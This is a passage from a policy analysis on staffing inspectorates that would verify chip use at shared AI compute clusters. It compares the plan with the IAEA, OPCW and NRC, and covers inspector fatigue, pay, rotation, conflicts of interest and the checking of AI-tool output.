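Sharing a cluster can also raise the number of inspectors needed. If each of four groups of tenants insisted on its own team of five, the inspectorate would need 500 people. As a compromise, each visit could have two shared inspectors for the building and the network, plus three for each group. That would take 14 people per visit and 350 inspectors in total.

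The formula also applies to each skill separately. With one machine-learning specialist on every visit, the inspectorate needs 25 of them, and it can't make up for a shortage by hiring more lawyers. If an accountant and a lawyer each spent four days in the office on every visit, and each person had 200 available days, the 300 visits would need 12 office staff in addition to the inspectors.

The assumption about available days agrees fairly well with nuclear practice. According to the IAEA's *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector*, around 280 inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field in 2021, or about 52 days each. In the example, each inspector makes 12 visits a year, which comes to 48 days in the field if four of the ten days per visit are on site. The IAEA's vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P3)* gives the expected official travel as around 100 days a year,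 so an inspectorate that planned on much more might struggle to recruit.

### Posting inspectors at the site

A resident inspector works permanently at one site. Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. Each inspector works about 1,750 hours after leave and training, so each post needs about five people, and 50 sites with one post each need about 250. This assumes far more days on duty than the 120 used for visiting inspectors, because residents write fewer long reports and don't travel.

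For 50 sites, visiting teams need half as many people as round-the-clock posts at six visits a year. At 12 visits, both need 250 people, and above that the posts need fewer. But a post staffed by five people has only one on duty at a time, and possibly none of the five can judge a training program. Full control of a perimeter can take many more people. Thirty Americans watched the missile factory at Votkinsk, and at that rate 50 sites would need 1,500.

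The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a less expensive arrangement. For decades it has normally posted at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They work mainly in the daytime, and specialists visit for particular checks. At two per site, 50 clusters would need 100 residents. Two visits a year to each cluster by a specialist team of five would take about 42 more inspectors. The total would be about 142, only 17 more than would be needed for six visits a year without residents.

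Resident inspectors would have plenty to do, since checking the 125 seals that maintenance might break in a month would alone take about 31 hours at 15 minutes per seal. They could also order the operator to preserve evidence as soon as an alarm sounded. The cost of a night shift is harder to justify if cameras cover the doors and the operator does no planned maintenance at night.

### Existing inspectorates

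The example's 125 inspectors would be slightly more than the OPCW has for chemical weapons and fewer than half as many as the IAEA has for nuclear safeguards. *Safeguards*, a 2022 issue of the IAEA's bulletin, reports about 275 regularly deployed inspectors among some 870 staff in the safeguards department. The IAEA has also reported about 385 "designated" inspectors, which is presumably higher because some of them seldom travel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of OPCW inspectors at about 100, which is not an official count.

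| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Inspections | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 275 regularly deployed | Nearly 3,000 verification activities in 2025 | €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026 |
| OPCW | About 100 | 210 industrial inspections approved for 2026, 241 for 2027 | €33.2 million for verification in 2026 |
| NRC residents | Normally at least two per plant, so roughly 100 or more | Continuous presence | Part of an agency budget of a little under $1 billion in recent years |

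The IAEA's activity figure comes from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and its budget figure comes from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The chemical weapons figures come from the OPCW (2025) budget decision. The NRC's budget also pays for licensing and research, so it is a poor measure of what resident inspectors cost.

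The IAEA carries out about 11 verification activities a year for each inspector. The OPCW has approved only about two industrial inspections per inspector, although its staff also have other duties, such as staying ready for challenge inspections. The example assumes 2.4 visits per inspector, close to the OPCW's figure. That seems reasonable for clusters, where a team would have to review unfamiliar records and programs. An inspectorate working at the IAEA's rate would need fewer people, but it probably couldn't reach that rate until it had standard instruments at every site.

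Inspectors also need support. At the IAEA's ratio, an organisation with 125 inspectors would have about 395 people in total. The three IAEA divisions that carry out inspections receive €68.6 million, or 40%, of the 2026 verification budget. Much of the rest pays for instruments (€25.0 million), information technology (€18.2 million), information analysis (€14.4 million) and laboratories and other analytical services (€12.6 million).

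The OPCW spends about €330,000 a year on verification per inspector, and the IAEA about €620,000. At those rates, a cluster inspectorate with 125 inspectors would cost roughly €42 million to €78 million a year. If each of the 50 sites had 100,000 chips, the higher figure would come to about €16 per chip per year, which is less than the rent for two hours' use of one chip at the rate Google pays SpaceX.

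Established inspectorates still have trouble getting money. Members held the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at the previous year's level, despite growing demand for its services. The EU complained that €124.2 million in contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid. The OPCW cut its industrial inspections for 2026 from the usual 241 to 210. India argued in *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement to the OPCW's governing council, that the same budget could have paid for all 241. If a cluster inspectorate relied on annual contributions from governments, tenants might expect fewer inspections in years when money was short. A charge per chip, collected in advance, would provide steadier funding.

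### Tired inspectors and familiar sites

Studies of food inspectors suggest that some inspector-days are better than others, but the staffing formula counts them all equally. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants, shops and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. It used statistical controls to separate the effect of scheduling from differences between inspectors and businesses.

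Inspectors cited about 3.7% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They cited more violations after visiting a business with poor or worsening compliance, and bad results at the previous visit had a stronger effect than good ones. Ibanez and Toffel estimated that removing the effects of the daily timetable and doubling the effects of the previous visit would raise citations by about 11%.

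Two other studies found that inspectors returning to a site report fewer violations than inspectors who are new to it. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) used records of Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. In the raw data, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7–17.5% more violations than returning inspectors did on their second visit. Part of the gap arose because some inspectors are stricter than others, and part because newcomers had a fresh view of the restaurant. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Audit teams reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, and also if the team was less experienced or less well trained.

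None of these studies assigned inspectors at random. A longer list of violations is also not always more accurate, because a newcomer may record trivial faults that a returning inspector sensibly ignores. The effects should be weaker for tasks with a clear right answer, such as comparing serial numbers, than for judging whether an engineer's explanation is believable. Still, if detection fell in the same way as citations, an inspector six hours into the day would miss about a fifth of what the same person would have found in the morning. A sample of 300 chips would then have to grow to about 375 to give the same assurance.

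Inspectors should do the work that needs the most judgement early in the day. Two people could share the five hours it takes to read 300 serial numbers. The team should be free to stop at a fixed time and continue the next day, so that nobody rushes to get home. To stop the operator from replacing chips overnight, inspectors can seal the hall and keep the rest of the sample secret. When a team has just inspected a badly run site, someone who was not there could review the team's findings at the next site.

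A visiting inspectorate loses little by rotating its inspectors. If it assigned 125 inspectors to 50 sites at random, each would return to a given site about once every four years. Sending one person from the previous visit with four newcomers would preserve some knowledge of the building. The newcomers would still need experience of other clusters, given what Short and colleagues found about inexperienced teams.

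Resident inspectors get to know a site much better than visiting ones and would notice a new cable sooner, but they also have more time to make friends there. The NRC normally limits its residents to seven years at one plant. The IAEA moves its inspectors between divisions, partly to keep them impartial. At a cluster with five residents, the inspectorate could replace one every six months. Each would stay for two and a half years, and at least three would always have a year or more of experience at the site.

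### Pay, recruitment and conflicts of interest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, but vacancy notices roughly support the inspector range. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* estimates pay at $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. Experienced staff can earn more. IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* lists at least $157,000 free of tax, with help towards rent and school fees. An engineer at the bottom of the industry range would still earn about three times that amount.

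The pay gap affects some of the seven skills more than others. Accountants, lawyers and interviewers get fewer offers from AI companies than people who can analyze a training program in detail. Paying 25 machine-learning specialists $500,000 each instead of $130,000 would cost an extra $9.25 million a year. That is small for the industry, roughly what Google pays SpaceX for seven hours of computing, but public pay scales seldom allow one specialist to earn about four times as much as a colleague of the same rank.

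Hiring and training inspectors also takes time. An older IAEA article reports that the agency receives about 250 applications a year and hires 15 to 25 inspectors. New inspectors train for five or six months, begin work under supervision and have a mentor for their first year. At 25 recruits a year, an inspectorate would need five years to reach 125 people, even if nobody left.

The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. With that limit, an inspectorate of 125 would have to replace about 18 people a year, equal to most of the IAEA's usual intake. If everyone left after a single 36-month contract, the length the IAEA offers a senior inspector, it would have to replace about 42 a year.

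A tenure limit keeps inspectors from becoming complacent, but it also makes them look for their next job while they still have access to confidential records. For machine-learning engineers, the obvious next employer may be a company they inspect. An inspectorate could set different limits for different skills. Interviewers and accountants improve with practice and could stay longer. Engineers could serve for two or three years, while their knowledge of current methods is fresh, and then be barred for a time from working for any company whose secrets they had seen.

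Secondment, in which a company or government lends an employee for a fixed period, could fill the gap faster, but it would let someone who expects to return to tenant A read tenant B's records. Seconded company staff could safely build tools, train inspectors and explain new hardware, as long as they never saw evidence from a competitor. Government laboratories and universities would be better sources of inspectors for the visits, although national regulators would still have to check their research funding and shareholdings.

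Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid at a shared site because having worked for one tenant can disqualify an inspector from examining that tenant's rivals as well. Suppose the 25 machine-learning specialists came in equal numbers from five developers, three of which rent chips at the same cluster. Only the ten from the other two developers could inspect it without finding a former employer among the tenants. With six visits a year, each of the ten would return about every 20 months instead of every four years, so a strict rule against conflicts would weaken rotation. An inspectorate could relax the rule after a few years for people who had sold their shares in the former employer, since technical secrets in AI go out of date quickly.

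### AI tools and the people who check them

Nuclear inspectors already rely on instruments for much of their monitoring. According to Xinhua, in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Sealing every server at 50 sites the size of the hypothetical cluster would take 625,000 seals, about 26 times as many as the IAEA verified that year. Inspectors could check only a sample by hand, but software that compares photographs of seals could examine far more, provided somebody controlled the camera.

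AI tools could also sort logs by tenant, link the short jobs that make up one long training run, and match repair tickets with discarded parts. If they cut the work per visit from ten days to seven, the example would need 88 inspectors instead of 125. Adding a day per visit to check the tools' output would raise that to 100. The savings would come almost entirely from preparation and reporting, because a person still has to open the server and interview the engineer in person.

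Inspectors should check the output of AI tools because the tools make mistakes that people can overlook, as the Hugging Face investigators found with the agents that read their transcripts. Inspectors could plant false entries in a copy of the records before the tool reads it. If they planted 60 and the tool found them all, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. A cheat may use a kind of false entry that nobody thought to plant, so inspectors should also reread a random sample of the records the tool has cleared. As with chips, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a recognisable mistake if 1% of the records contain one. At two minutes each, that takes one person ten hours, or two people five hours.

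If A and B both develop models in the cluster, the tool should use a third developer's model. The inspectorate would also have to run that model on computers it controls, because sending B's logs to an outside AI service would disclose them to another company. Using two models from unrelated developers would help reveal mistakes, though the same misleading text could cause errors in both.

An inspector should not accuse a tenant based only on a tool's conclusion. If software reports that 1,250 of tenant B's chips were training a model in March, a named inspector should trace the claim back to the original meter readings and job records, then sign the finding. Tenant B could then contest the evidence, and the inspector would have to explain it.
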